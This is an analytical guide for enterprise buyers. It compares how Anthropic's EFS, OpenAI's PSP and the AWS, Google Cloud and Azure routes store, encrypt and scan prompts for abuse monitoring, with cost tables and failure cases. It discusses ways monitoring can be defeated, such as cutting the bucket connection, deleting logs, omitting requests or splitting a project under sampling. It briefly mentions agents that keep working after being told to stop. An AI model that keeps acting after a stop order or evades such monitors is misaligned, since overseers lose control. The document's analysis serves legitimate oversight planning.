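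An alert can reveal a lot even if it contains no text. Suppose a drug company's account produces three Safety Cases about biological weapons in a week. Anthropic would know that something in the company's research had triggered the software, and when. A law firm might consider even that confidential. Neither Metz nor Abdullahi lists the fields that Anthropic receives, so a customer should ask to see a sample of the metadata and ask how long Anthropic keeps it. Under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

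It is also unclear how the alert reaches Anthropic from Bedrock. Help Net Security reported that the entire data flow stays within the cloud provider's environment, on routes the provider operates. AWS promises not to share content with model developers, but that promise would still allow it to pass on an alert. Either Anthropic gets no alert from Bedrock, or the promise covers the text but not the metadata. The second seems more likely, because Turow described the alert as a general feature.

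Anthropic needs some of this information to do its job. If a customer ignores ten Safety Cases about the same stolen key, Anthropic would find out only from an alert or from the customer.

### Choosing the three options

In September Anthropic presented EFS as three options that a company could adopt separately: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. None of them changes the model's behaviour, API prices or request limits. Accounts of the November beta describe the three as a single package, so a buyer who wants only one should check that Anthropic still offers it separately.

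If a customer chooses not to use its own storage, the operator keeps the log under the ordinary 30-day rule. The customer avoids running a storage bucket, but the notices and contract changes that banks wanted to avoid become necessary again.

Declining customer-managed keys matters less if the customer owns the bucket. The cloud provider's default encryption still protects the files on disk, and the customer can still cut off the monitoring software by changing the bucket's access policy. The customer gives up a second, independent way to cut it off and a separate record of each use of the key. Declining matters more for a log that stays with Anthropic, because the key is the customer's only direct technical means of shutting Anthropic out.

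Without fully automated review, human reviewers approved under Anthropic's retention policy, or AWS employees on Bedrock, may still read flagged conversations. Some customers may prefer this. For example, a software company with no security analysts on duty at weekends might want an experienced reviewer to look at a possible key theft on a Saturday night, even if the reviewer sees its source code.

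If a company chose its own storage but kept human review, Anthropic's reviewers would need access to the company's bucket, and Anthropic has not explained how that would work. The reverse combination, in which Anthropic or the cloud provider stores the log and only software reads it, is easier to picture. It might suit a smaller firm that objects to outside readers but does not want to manage storage, though the firm would still have to handle the alerts.

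### When something fails

Anthropic has clearly documented one failure, in which requests to Fable 5 are rejected because the workspace doesn't have the required data retention. The error message includes an instruction to enable retention, so the mistake is immediately obvious.

A request from the wrong workspace can also succeed when it should fail. Suppose a bank has no general ZDR agreement and sets up EFS in one workspace for its merger team. If an analyst uses a key from another workspace with standard retention, Claude answers normally and Anthropic stores the text for 30 days. The response may not show the analyst that this has happened. A company can reduce the risk by removing access to Covered Models (Anthropic's term for models with the 30-day rule) from every other workspace that handles confidential work.

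Much less is known about failures after the set-up is complete. A cloud bucket rarely fills up like a disk, but it can become unreachable if the provider has an outage, an administrator deletes it or the company fails to pay its bill. Neither Anthropic's retention guide nor the press accounts of the beta explain whether Claude then stops answering. There are several ways to design the system, each with a cost:

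- Claude could refuse requests until the bucket returns. No traffic would escape monitoring, but a storage fault would take down every application that depends on the model.
- The service could keep answering and hold the text in a temporary store. The log would stay complete, but Anthropic or the cloud provider would be keeping data for as long as the fault lasted.
- The service could keep answering and discard the text. That would preserve both privacy and availability, but anyone able to break the connection to the bucket could switch off the monitoring.

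A customer needs to know which of these applies before it puts an important service on EFS. A hospital might reasonably accept a gap in the log to keep a tool that its staff use on the ward, while a banking supervisor might prefer that a bank's trading systems stop rather than run with a gap in the log.

When a customer disables its key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data it protects within about an hour, so an emergency plan cannot rely on this step to cut off access instantly. If someone deletes the key, the data is lost for good. Anthropic's key overview does not address whether requests to Claude continue after a key is disabled. These rules concern data that Anthropic stores, so a key on the customer's own bucket may behave differently.

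A wrong permission can be harder to notice. If the service can write to the bucket but the monitoring software cannot read from it, the log grows normally while the scans find nothing. The security team receives no Safety Cases and may conclude that there is no misuse. Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor the press accounts of the beta mention a warning for this, though Anthropic may have built one. A team can set an alert on its own audit log for when the monitoring software's successful reads stop.

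Permissions can also be too broad. An employee who misuses Claude and has permission to delete files could remove the evidence before the next scan. The bucket's administrator should therefore not be able to erase recent records alone, and both Amazon and Google offer settings that prevent deletion for a fixed period. Before launch, the customer should test what happens when the bucket is blocked, a trial key is disabled, or the read permission is removed, and record what Claude does and who receives a warning each time.

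### What it costs

For EFS, the cloud provider charges for storage, each read and write, use of the encryption key and any data that leaves its network. The total depends more on how the service packages the log than on how much text the log contains.

The table assumes a company that sends two million requests a day and stores 20 KB for each, about the size of a ten-page document with its summary. That is 40 GB a day, or 1,200 GB over 30 days. The prices are also assumptions, and readers will need to replace them with current list prices for their region. The middle column assumes that each request becomes a separate file, and the last column assumes that the service bundles 100 requests into each file. In both cases, the software reads every file once.

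| Item and assumed price | One request per file | 100 requests per file |
|---|---|---|
| Storage at $0.023 per GB a month | $27.60 | $27.60 |
| Writes at $0.005 per 1,000 | $300.00 | $3.00 |
| Reads at $0.0004 per 1,000 | $24.00 | $0.24 |
| Key operations at $0.03 per 10,000 | $360.00 | $3.60 |
| Monthly total | $711.60 | $34.44 |

Storage is a small part of the first bill because sixty million separate files require sixty million writes, plus one key operation when the service writes each file and another when the software reads it. Bundling cuts the total by about 95%. Cloud providers also offer ways to reuse a key for many files, which would lower the key charges even without bundling.

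The number of scans could change the result substantially. If the software ran every 15 minutes and reread all sixty million files each time, it would make 2,880 passes in 30 days, and read charges alone would be about $69,000. Anthropic expects the fees to be "immaterial", so the software presumably reads only new data or bundles the files. A customer can check the fees cheaply by running EFS on a small share of its traffic for a week and looking at the bill.

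Agents often resend the whole conversation at every step, so their requests can be far larger than the 20 KB assumed above. If the log keeps each prompt in full, the same number of requests at 400 KB each would fill 24,000 GB and cost $552 a month to store. The cloud provider may also charge for data transfer if the monitoring software runs outside its network. At an assumed $0.09 per GB, reading the original 1,200 GB once would add $108.

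This last charge could arise even on Claude Platform on AWS, because Anthropic may process requests and store data outside AWS for workspaces created before 18 September 2026. Customers with these older workspaces should ask where the scans run.

None of these sums is large for a company that makes two million requests a day. The people who handle the alerts will probably cost more than the bucket, since even the highest plausible storage bill, without repeated scans, is well below one analyst's salary.

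### When another company resells Claude

Many businesses use Claude inside another company's product, such as a legal research service or a coding assistant. That company, the reseller, holds the contract with Anthropic or the cloud provider, and every request uses its key. Unless someone arranges otherwise, the log would go to the reseller's bucket and the Safety Cases to its security team.

An end customer, such as a bank, that refused to let Anthropic hold its prompts would now have a software supplier holding them. If the bank already trusts that supplier with similar documents, little would change. But the bank's staff would not control the log, and might not learn that the monitoring had flagged one of their conversations.

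Anthropic said in September that it was still working to support third-party products whose customers are eligible for EFS. Statements it published from such companies suggest different arrangements. Snowflake wrote that data would stay "in the customer's environment, under keys they control". Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, wrote that customer data and identities would "never leave our side", which sounds as though Cognition would hold the log. Neither company explained the set-up in detail, and the system had not yet launched.

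AWS's temporary arrangement was narrower, offering eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 "for internal use" until the end of December. On a plain reading, a bank could use it for its own analysts, but a software company could not use it to serve paying clients. AWS did not define the phrase in its announcement, so a reseller that has been using the offer should check its contract.

A reseller could give each client its own workspace and connect it to a bucket in that client's account. This would put the log where the client wants it and keep clients' traffic separate. Anthropic has not said publicly whether the beta allows one organisation to connect many buckets in other companies' accounts. If it does not, the reseller will have a mixed log and must keep its own record of which transcript belongs to which client. Without that record, it could receive a Safety Case about a stolen password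 and not know which client to contact.

Resellers should also be careful about how they identify clients to Anthropic. The Claude API's user profiles feature lets a company send Anthropic information about its end customers. Anthropic keeps this data under its standard policy until the company deletes it, and ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) does not cover it. A reseller using this feature could therefore leave a list of its clients with Anthropic even if Anthropic stores none of its prompts.

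## Setting up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's PSP comes in two forms. ZDR with PSP keeps the log in storage that the customer controls, while under Private Retention with PSP, OpenAI stores the text. The rollout began in September 2026, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. PSP is for eligible enterprise and API customers. Nothing changes for ChatGPT Free, Plus, Go or Pro users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

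### The six data settings

In its developer documentation, OpenAI distinguishes the abuse monitoring log from "application state", the data a feature saves in order to work, such as an uploaded file. Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR both remove the customer's text from the abuse log, but only ZDR also stops eligible features from saving that text.

Suppose a bank's tool sends a loan agreement through OpenAI's Responses API, an interface for submitting prompts and receiving answers. By default, OpenAI saves the response for at least 30 days. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, it still does so unless the bank's programmers turn storage off in each request. Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), OpenAI treats storage as off even if the programmers turn it on in a request.

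The table compares all six settings. OpenAI does not state who holds the encryption key in every case, so "presumably" marks an inference.

| Setting | Where the text is stored | Who holds the key | Human review by OpenAI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's abuse log, for up to 30 days | Presumably OpenAI | Possible | Applies automatically |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Not in the abuse log, but some features save it with OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI, for saved data | Not through the abuse log | Customer applies, OpenAI approves |
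| ZDR | Not stored by OpenAI on eligible features | No stored text to encrypt | No | Customer applies, OpenAI approves |
| ZDR with PSP | Customer-controlled storage | Presumably the customer | No, unless the customer shares text | Customer sets it up and must meet OpenAI's requirements |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted log on OpenAI's infrastructure | Not specified | Only if the law requires it | OpenAI, with written notice |
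| Safety Retention | OpenAI, for text that its classifiers flag | Not specified | Possible for flagged text | OpenAI, with written notice |

Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception to every row.

A customer that wants ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring applies through OpenAI's sales team and accepts additional requirements. It also takes responsibility for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and for any moderation or reporting the law requires. Once OpenAI approves the application, a Data Retention tab appears in the customer's account settings, where an administrator can choose a setting for the whole organisation or a single project.

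A project can be set to "None", which disables the controls and restores the ordinary 30-day log. The project's users might not notice, so a bank should limit who can change the setting and check it regularly. OpenAI doesn't list PSP among the choices for this tab. Customers set up ZDR with PSP using a separate guide, and OpenAI itself switches organisations to Private Retention or Safety Retention.

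Safety Retention is the harshest outcome for a customer that started with ZDR. OpenAI reserves it for cases where it is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". OpenAI staff may then read text that the classifiers flag, including text flagged by mistake. Staff at other companies may read it too. OpenAI's June 2026 list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle customers' data for it, provides for some of them to help review flagged content and keep samples during the review. The same passage deals with custom versions of ChatGPT, so an API customer should ask whether the arrangement also covers API traffic.

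### How ZDR with PSP works

The customer first sets up storage it controls and meets the technical and operational requirements in OpenAI's setup guide. It then sends requests to the model as before. The existing safety systems still check each interaction separately, and PSP adds a second layer that examines related interactions together.

That second layer needs a record to examine. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the August announcement of PSP, the content in ZDR deployments "remains on infrastructure the customer controls". The announcement doesn't specify whether OpenAI's service writes the record, as Anthropic's does in EFS, or the customer's own software does. If the customer's software writes it, an employee misusing the model could try to leave out the incriminating requests, so OpenAI would need a way to check that the record was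 complete.

Automated systems then look for patterns in the record. OpenAI mentions users who repeatedly test the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also wants to catch agents that keep working after being told to stop. Two consecutive messages may be enough to show that an agent didn't stop, but detecting coordination across different companies' accounts raises the same problem as in EFS, because the logs are separate.

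To link them, the system would have to carry some information from one log to another. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made a related point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without some form of memory. The customer's log could serve as that memory. But OpenAI might also keep counts, summaries or risk scores between scans, and its ZDR promise covers only prompts and responses. A customer should ask what derived data OpenAI keeps, for how long, and whether it combines that data with other customers'.

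Where the analysis runs matters just as much. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* attributes the scans to OpenAI's automated systems, but that could describe either of two designs:

- OpenAI's software runs inside the customer's account and reads the log there. The text stays where it is, and only the result leaves. The customer provides the computing power and has to let software that it didn't write read its most sensitive records.
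- The text travels from the customer's storage to OpenAI's machines, which decrypt it, analyse it and discard it. The customer has less to run, but every stored prompt goes back to OpenAI for at least one more reading.

Both designs are consistent with the August announcement. Under the second, a bank could stop future scans by revoking OpenAI's access, but it could not withdraw text that OpenAI's machines were already processing.

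OpenAI's data controls documentation does not specify where the scans run or the storage period for ZDR with PSP. It refers customers to the setup guide and to a technical white paper, which OpenAI had promised for September. A security team should find both answers there, or get them in writing, before it sizes its storage or writes a deletion rule. The default setting's 30-day limit applies to OpenAI's own log, so the team should not assume that it also applies to storage in the team's own account.

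### What the signal contains

If the analysis finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, according to a diagram in the August announcement. In the text, OpenAI describes what it receives as "a narrowly defined signal indicating the type of activity involved".

The signal presumably also identifies the account, because OpenAI uses it to decide whether to act against the customer. As with EFS, such a signal can reveal something about a client's work even if it contains no text.

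OpenAI's staff also cannot tell from a signal as limited as "cyber, high severity" whether a bank's testers are attacking their own systems with permission or a thief is using the bank's key. OpenAI expects customers to investigate in their own systems and to share text if they want to appeal or clarify what happened. Customers therefore need readable, searchable records, which not every storage bucket provides. In August, Gogia told CBINEWS that PSP was a way to detect misuse while protecting privacy, not a forensic record for the company.

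European customers also have reason to check where the signal goes. OpenAI can store a customer's content in a chosen region, but it exempts "system data", which includes metadata without customer content. A category and a severity would probably count as system data. If so, a German bank could keep every prompt in Europe while the alerts about them went to the United States.

### Private Retention and the missing customer key

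In August, OpenAI said it was developing a version of PSP in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys the customer controlled. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys and so "cannot access the underlying content". This would suit a company that wanted to deny OpenAI's staff access to its text but did not want to run its own storage.

In August, OpenAI said that its staff would be unable to read the text. Its current description of Private Retention is weaker, promising encrypted logs and no human review "unless required by applicable law", and it does not mention customer-controlled keys.

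That exception suggests that OpenAI can produce readable text if required. It is not conclusive, because the automated review must decrypt the log whoever controls the key, and a court might order OpenAI to use that access. But if a customer could lock the log, OpenAI would have good reason to advertise it, most obviously in its description of Private Retention.

OpenAI may not have dropped the August plan. The documentation gives "Eyes Off" as the former name of Private Retention, so the company may have moved an older arrangement under the PSP label while it continued to work on customer keys. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* also describes Enterprise Key Management, which lets customers control their own keys, but does not connect it to Private Retention. OpenAI refers customers to Appendix A of the white paper for details of Private Retention. Unless the appendix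 or a contract gives the customer control of the key, a buyer should assume that OpenAI holds it.

It is also not entirely clear how much text OpenAI keeps. Its general description implies that it keeps all customer content. But in a note on the Decisions API, which follows the same Private Retention policy as the Responses API, OpenAI says it may keep "flagged content and a sample of requests" for automated review.

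Sampling improves privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI kept a random 10% of requests, and that an attacker split a project into ten requests, none of which a classifier flagged. On average, one of the ten would reach the log. The chance of at least two reaching it, the minimum needed to see any pattern, is about 26%. If OpenAI sampled whole conversations or accounts instead, it would preserve more of the pattern in those it selected but would miss the rest entirely. A customer should ask for both the sampling rate and the method, because they determine how much of its text OpenAI holds and how much protection the customer gets in return.

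### When the promises do not apply

OpenAI can withdraw Modified Abuse Monitoring, as well as ZDR, for particular customers and models. It must give a customer written notice before moving them to Private Retention, but it does not specify how far in advance or what reasons would justify the move. It could decide that a new model is too risky to offer without a log, or that a particular customer is too risky to serve without one. The customer could then accept the new terms or use a model that still qualified for ZDR.

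This weakens the promise OpenAI used to distinguish itself from Anthropic in August, when it said PSP was "designed so we can continue to offer ZDR". OpenAI may well intend to keep offering ZDR, but a law firm that has told its clients that no AI company stores their documents is relying on a setting that OpenAI can withdraw. The firm should negotiate a notice period long enough to warn its clients and move its work, and make sure that OpenAI's notice reaches someone who will read it.

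A customer that loses ZDR also becomes more exposed to legal demands. In the New York Times case, OpenAI answered that it had never stored ZDR customers' data, but that answer would not work for a customer on Private Retention. If the customer controls the storage, a court would have to get the stored prompts from the customer, or perhaps from its cloud provider.

The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies under ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Private Retention, because US law requires OpenAI to report such material. A children's hospital that uploads clinical photographs should plan for false alarms, in which a person at OpenAI could see a patient's image even if the hospital has chosen the strictest setting.

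For other patient data, US healthcare customers must sign an agreement with OpenAI called a Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum. After OpenAI moves a customer that has signed it to Private Retention or Safety Retention, the customer may keep sending patient records through eligible parts of the API. Under Safety Retention, however, OpenAI's staff might read a record that a classifier had flagged.

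These settings do not cover many of OpenAI's features. OpenAI lists 28 endpoints, which are web addresses that each provide one function of the API, and 13 of them qualify for ZDR. The endpoints for agents, files, fine-tuning and batch jobs do not. If a company runs its agents on OpenAI's agents endpoint, OpenAI stores the agents' data until someone deletes it, as Anthropic does with Managed Agents.

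Only the Responses, Chat Completions and Decisions endpoints qualify for Private Retention and Safety Retention. Image generation, live voice and embeddings, which turn text into numbers for search, qualify for ZDR but not for either of these. A customer that receives a withdrawal notice should list the endpoints it uses with the affected model and ask which terms will apply to each. Otherwise, it might find that one of its tools has gone back to the default log.

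Eligible endpoints also store some data for short periods. When a program uses the Responses API's background mode, OpenAI saves the response for about ten minutes so that the program can collect it. OpenAI also saves audio output for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue. If a model calls an outside service during a task, that service's own retention policy applies to the data it receives, so a bank that has set up ZDR correctly could still send client data to a software supplier that keeps it for years.

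### PSP and EFS compared

The table compares ZDR with PSP and the version of EFS that uses the customer's own storage and fully automated review. These are the closest equivalents.

| | ZDR with PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Customer-controlled storage | Customer's own cloud bucket |
| Storage period | Not in OpenAI's data controls documentation | At least 30 days |
| Customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case with the category, status and transcript identifiers |
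| Developer receives | Category and severity | An alert and metadata, with no published list of fields |
| Default reviewer | Customer | Customer |
| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI's systems, in an unspecified location | The cloud provider on cloud-operated routes, presumably Anthropic on developer-operated ones |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their storage arrangements in ways that make them sound more different than they are. OpenAI says it has preserved zero data retention, while Anthropic says it still requires 30 days of retention. In both systems, the customer stores the text and the developer promises not to, so a bank using either one has to protect a log of confidential prompts. The headline on Metz's article even called EFS a "zero data retention option".

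The difference over who receives alerts is also mostly one of wording, since both systems alert the customer and the developer. OpenAI has been more specific about what it receives, which makes its claim easier to test. In August, Gogia told CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. That fairly described Anthropic's June rule, but EFS now has much the same division as PSP.

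In both systems the customer's staff are the first people who can read a flagged conversation. OpenAI is more open about keeping the final decision on enforcement, but Anthropic may still be able to close an EFS customer's account.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's fallback arrangements differ. A customer that doesn't use EFS knows in advance that Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to every Covered Model, with possible human review. OpenAI's rule is more lenient at first because an approved customer can have ZDR, but OpenAI can later withdraw ZDR from that customer alone. A company with a good record may prefer OpenAI's approach because it may never face the stricter terms. A company whose ordinary work looks suspicious, such as a security firm or a vaccine laboratory, may prefer Anthropic's more predictable rule, despite the open question over its two-year exception for flagged text.

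On routes that AWS or Google operates, EFS monitoring depends on that provider. In OpenAI's descriptions of PSP, cloud providers have no such role, though a customer would probably rent storage from one.

*OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a report from a Chinese news site, overstates both systems as they stand when it says the two companies are moving from a promise not to look at customers' data to a design in which they cannot see it. The claim does not fit Private Retention at all, where the description rests on OpenAI's promise. OpenAI's private inference, which is still in early tests, is meant to close part of the gap. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the open challenges. A customer may examine the monitoring software and approve it, but the next update could give different software access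 to the same log.

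## Choosing between AWS, Google Cloud and Azure

AWS runs Claude on Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic runs it on Claude Platform on AWS. A bank can sign in to either with AWS credentials and pay through AWS. Google Cloud has a similar pair, labeled "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". Whether the cloud provider or the developer runs the model usually matters more than which cloud the bank chooses, because it determines which company handles the bank's text.

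### Cloud-operated or developer-operated

In the November beta of EFS, AWS and Google run the monitoring on the routes they operate, and all the data stays in their environments, as Help Net Security reported. A bank that already keeps its files with one of them does not have to let another company handle client data.

On a developer-operated route, Anthropic receives every prompt in readable form, so it is still a data processor even if EFS then puts the only stored copy in the bank's bucket. The bank may therefore still have to name Anthropic to its clients and amend its contracts, which were among the main complaints about the June rule. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock to organisations that need AWS to be the only processor or that need certain US government security approvals.

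The main advantage of a developer-operated route is access to features. Anthropic usually releases new features on Claude Platform on AWS the same day as on its own service, while AWS sets the schedule for Bedrock. In July, Bedrock did not offer Anthropic's code execution tool or Agent Skills, which are packaged instructions for jobs such as building a spreadsheet. New models can reach Bedrock much faster than new features. According to Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, AWS announced Fable 5 there within minutes of Anthropic's launch. A bank that mainly summarises documents would lose little by choosing Bedrock.

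Anthropic runs both Claude Platform and Claude Platform on AWS, under the same retention policy. On the latter, AWS checks the customer's identity, controls access and handles billing. Several other differences affect a security team:

- Signing up through AWS creates a new Anthropic organisation, and settings from an existing one do not carry over. A company with ZDR on Claude Platform should therefore not assume that it also has ZDR on Claude Platform on AWS.
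- A customer that wants its own key for data that Anthropic stores must use AWS's key service, not Google Cloud's or Azure's.
- The AWS region of a workspace does not determine where the model runs. In July, a customer could restrict processing to the United States for an extra 10% or let Anthropic use any of its data centres worldwide. There was no European option.
- Anthropic's programme for US healthcare data was not available on Claude Platform on AWS in July.

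Anthropic also points out that Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock have separate computing capacity, so a customer can switch to one if the other is full or fails. But switching from Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS would make Anthropic the data processor instead of AWS. If the bank's software switches automatically, client documents could go to Anthropic during an outage without anyone's approval.

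### AWS

AWS has the most detailed public documentation of the three clouds. The 23 November copy of its retention guide adds Fable 5.2 to the models for which customers without zero data retention (ZDR) must permit review by AWS staff.

A customer grants this permission separately in each AWS Region, so granting it in Virginia has no effect in Frankfurt. If the customer lets AWS route requests between Regions, AWS stores the log in the Region that processed the request. A German bank that wants to keep its logs in Germany therefore has to control where AWS routes its requests as well as where it grants the permission.

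Suppose the bank wants only its fraud team to use Fable. It can permit review for a single project, but only if the team uses Bedrock's newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle. The older endpoint, bedrock-runtime, does not recognise projects, so permission there covers the whole account in that Region. Other teams could then start using Fable without realising that AWS may read their prompts, though AWS does not store or review traffic to models such as Claude Opus 4.8 under any setting. AWS publishes a sample policy that blocks any setting allowing human review, which the bank could apply to every account except the fraud team's.

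AWS's terms leave unclear whether Anthropic receives EFS alerts from Bedrock. In June, AWS reserved the right to share "classifier metrics" with developers, meaning data about what its classifiers had found. The November text of the European edition no longer includes that statement but does not forbid such sharing.

For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only flagged traffic, which it analyses automatically. Eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for full zero data retention.

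AWS has little chance of detecting a project split into harmless-looking pieces if it looks only at flagged traffic. PSP is meant to address this, but AWS does not mention it in its November abuse-detection terms. OpenAI describes PSP as an option for its own enterprise and API customers. A company that uses OpenAI's models through any cloud provider should not count on having PSP unless that provider confirms it in writing.

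AWS's recent history is a reason for caution. When AWS accepted Anthropic's data-sharing condition in June, Securosis argued that it had destroyed Bedrock's main advantage, its position as a neutral party between companies and model developers, and that using Bedrock was now the same as buying directly from Anthropic, "with fewer features". AWS has since stopped the sharing, so the criticism no longer applies. But the episode showed that a developer can get a cloud provider to change its privacy terms for a new model on the day the model launches. A bank should therefore check the terms of each new model before staff can use it, even on a platform it has already approved.

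### Google Cloud

For most of its Gemini models, Google logs a prompt only if a classifier flags it. Google may keep a flagged prompt for up to 90 days, and its employees may read it. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than Google's standard online terms, are exempt by default.

Google's terms are stricter for what it calls "Advanced AI", meaning certain highly capable models from other developers. On 23 November, Google Cloud listed every version of Claude Mythos and Fable in this category, along with OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs all prompts and responses for these models for up to 30 days, and its employees may read flagged prompts. The terms for Advanced AI do not include the exemption for customers with a Master Agreement. A bank whose Gemini prompts were never logged would therefore have all its prompts and responses logged once it switched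 to Fable, even in the same cloud account.

Google applies these terms to a project once somebody accepts an addendum in its console. The standard administrator role for Google's AI platform includes permission to accept it, so an engineer who wants to try a new model could commit the whole company to the logging. Google suggests limiting who has this permission.

Customers cannot lock Google's abuse logs with customer-managed keys, a control that EFS is supposed to give them. Google can exempt projects from the addendum if a developer has approved them for ZDR, and EFS customers presumably need this exemption. Google's monitoring page did not mention EFS on the day the beta opened, so customers should ask their account team which terms apply.

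Google's documentation also conflicts with the promise that EFS data stays in Google's environment. It says that to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a customer "must enable sharing this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring". *Claude Fable 5’s 30-day retention*, a post on the developer site DEV, says the customer turns this setting on for each project. The requirement may apply only to customers without EFS or ZDR, or Google may have forgotten to remove it. It was already in the August version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, before EFS existed as a product.

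Another change between August and November makes an oversight less likely. Under the August text, Google alone ran the automated investigation of Advanced AI logs, but under the November text "Google and Model Providers" run it. This could mean that Google runs software written by Anthropic, which would fit EFS, or that Anthropic analyses the logs itself. A bank should get a written explanation from Google of what Anthropic receives before turning on the sharing setting.

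The "Anthropic managed" route on Google Cloud resembles Claude Platform on AWS. Customers use their Google credentials and pay through Google's marketplace, but get Anthropic's own service. The EFS beta's list of routes includes "Claude on Google Cloud" but doesn't specify whether that means the Anthropic-managed route or the Google-managed one. Anthropic named Google's Agent Platform, the Google-managed route, in its September announcement, so it is safer to assume the beta covers only that route until Anthropic confirms otherwise.

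### When Google is also the developer

Google has its own system for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its newest model whose name suggests fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and responses inside "the customer's environment" for up to 30 days, at no charge. Its software looks for patterns of use and turns the text into anonymised "shingles", which are usually short, overlapping fragments that a computer can compare to find similar passages.

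This resembles EFS, but the customer has less control. Customer-managed keys do not cover these logs either. The free storage also suggests that the customer does not manage the log as an ordinary bucket, so a buyer should ask whether customers can open, move or delete it. Google does not conduct human review for customers with a Master Agreement. For customers on its online terms, employees may read prompts that its classifiers flag.

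Buying a model from the company that also runs the cloud means fewer suppliers, but it removes the separation between the model's developer and the company that handles the customer's prompts. AWS can promise a Bedrock customer that Anthropic will never see its prompts, and AWS has its own commercial reasons to keep that promise. Google cannot offer the same protection for Gemini because it is both the developer and the cloud provider, so the customer has to rely on Google's internal controls to keep Gemini's developers away from the logs.

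### Azure

Azure customers cannot yet use EFS in their own cloud. In September, Anthropic promised customers of all three clouds "equivalent controls", but as of 25 November, support for Microsoft Foundry and Azure Blob Storage was still to come.

A company that runs everything on Azure could open an AWS or Google account to use EFS now, but it would have to assess another cloud supplier and train staff to secure the new account, which is the kind of work EFS was meant to avoid. For many companies, waiting is more sensible. A Foundry customer with interim ZDR should find out whether it will last until EFS supports Azure, since AWS ends its own interim ZDR on 31 December.

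Although Microsoft owns the machines, Foundry is a developer-operated route for Claude, because Anthropic's September retention guide still named Anthropic as the data processor. This legal position is easy to misread because Microsoft advertises Claude on Foundry as "hosted on Azure", with the usual Azure sign-in, access controls and billing. Before the general release, answers on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation and support site, described processing on outside infrastructure managed by the developer. The models have apparently moved onto Azure since then.

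Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service, which has its own ZDR and modified abuse monitoring programmes. According to the DEV post, neither covers Claude, and an answer on Microsoft Learn confirms this for ZDR. A bank that has secured ZDR for its GPT models on Azure could easily assume that ZDR also applies to Claude, which the bank can manage under the same Azure policies.

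Microsoft states in its announcement that ZDR is available for Claude in Foundry, but links those words to its data privacy page for OpenAI models. The claim also needs qualifying, because PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported in June that Anthropic's 30-day rule applied to Fable 5 on every platform. Anyone who wants ZDR on Foundry should get written confirmation from Anthropic that names the model and the Azure subscription.

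### The routes compared

The table shows what happens by default, without ZDR, EFS or PSP. All dates are in 2026 and show when each source was published or copied. The table excludes OpenAI's models on Azure because Microsoft sets their terms separately.

| Model and route | Abuse log | Who may read it | EFS or PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Claude Platform | Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days (June) | Approved Anthropic reviewers (June) | EFS in beta (23 November) |
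| Claude Fable on Claude Platform on AWS | Same policy as Claude Platform (July) | Same policy as Claude Platform (July) | EFS in beta (23 November) |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days (23 November) | AWS staff (23 November) | EFS in beta (23 November) |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google keeps all traffic for up to 30 days (23 November) | Google staff for flagged prompts; Fable 5 customers must also share data with Anthropic (23 November) | EFS in beta (23 November) |
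| Claude Fable in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days (June) | Approved Anthropic reviewers (June) | EFS and Azure Blob Storage announced but not available (25 November) |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days (4 November) | Automated analysis only, apart from suspected child abuse images (4 November) | No mention of PSP in AWS's terms (4 November) |
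| GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna on Google Cloud | Google keeps all traffic for up to 30 days (23 November) | Google staff for flagged prompts (23 November) | No mention of PSP in Google's terms (23 November) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) on Google Cloud | Google may log traffic in the customer's environment for up to 30 days (23 November) | Google staff for flagged prompts, except under a Master Agreement (23 November) | Google's own system (23 November) |

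The same OpenAI model can therefore produce a full log on Google Cloud and almost none on Bedrock. For Claude Fable with EFS, Bedrock is currently the easiest cloud-operated route to recommend, because AWS has clearly stated that the developer does not receive the text. Google may offer the same protection in practice, but its published terms don't make this clear.

### One accountable party for each activity

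When the developer writes the monitoring software, the cloud provider runs it and the customer stores the log, each can blame the others if something goes wrong. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out a method for dividing such duties. Its basic rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party.

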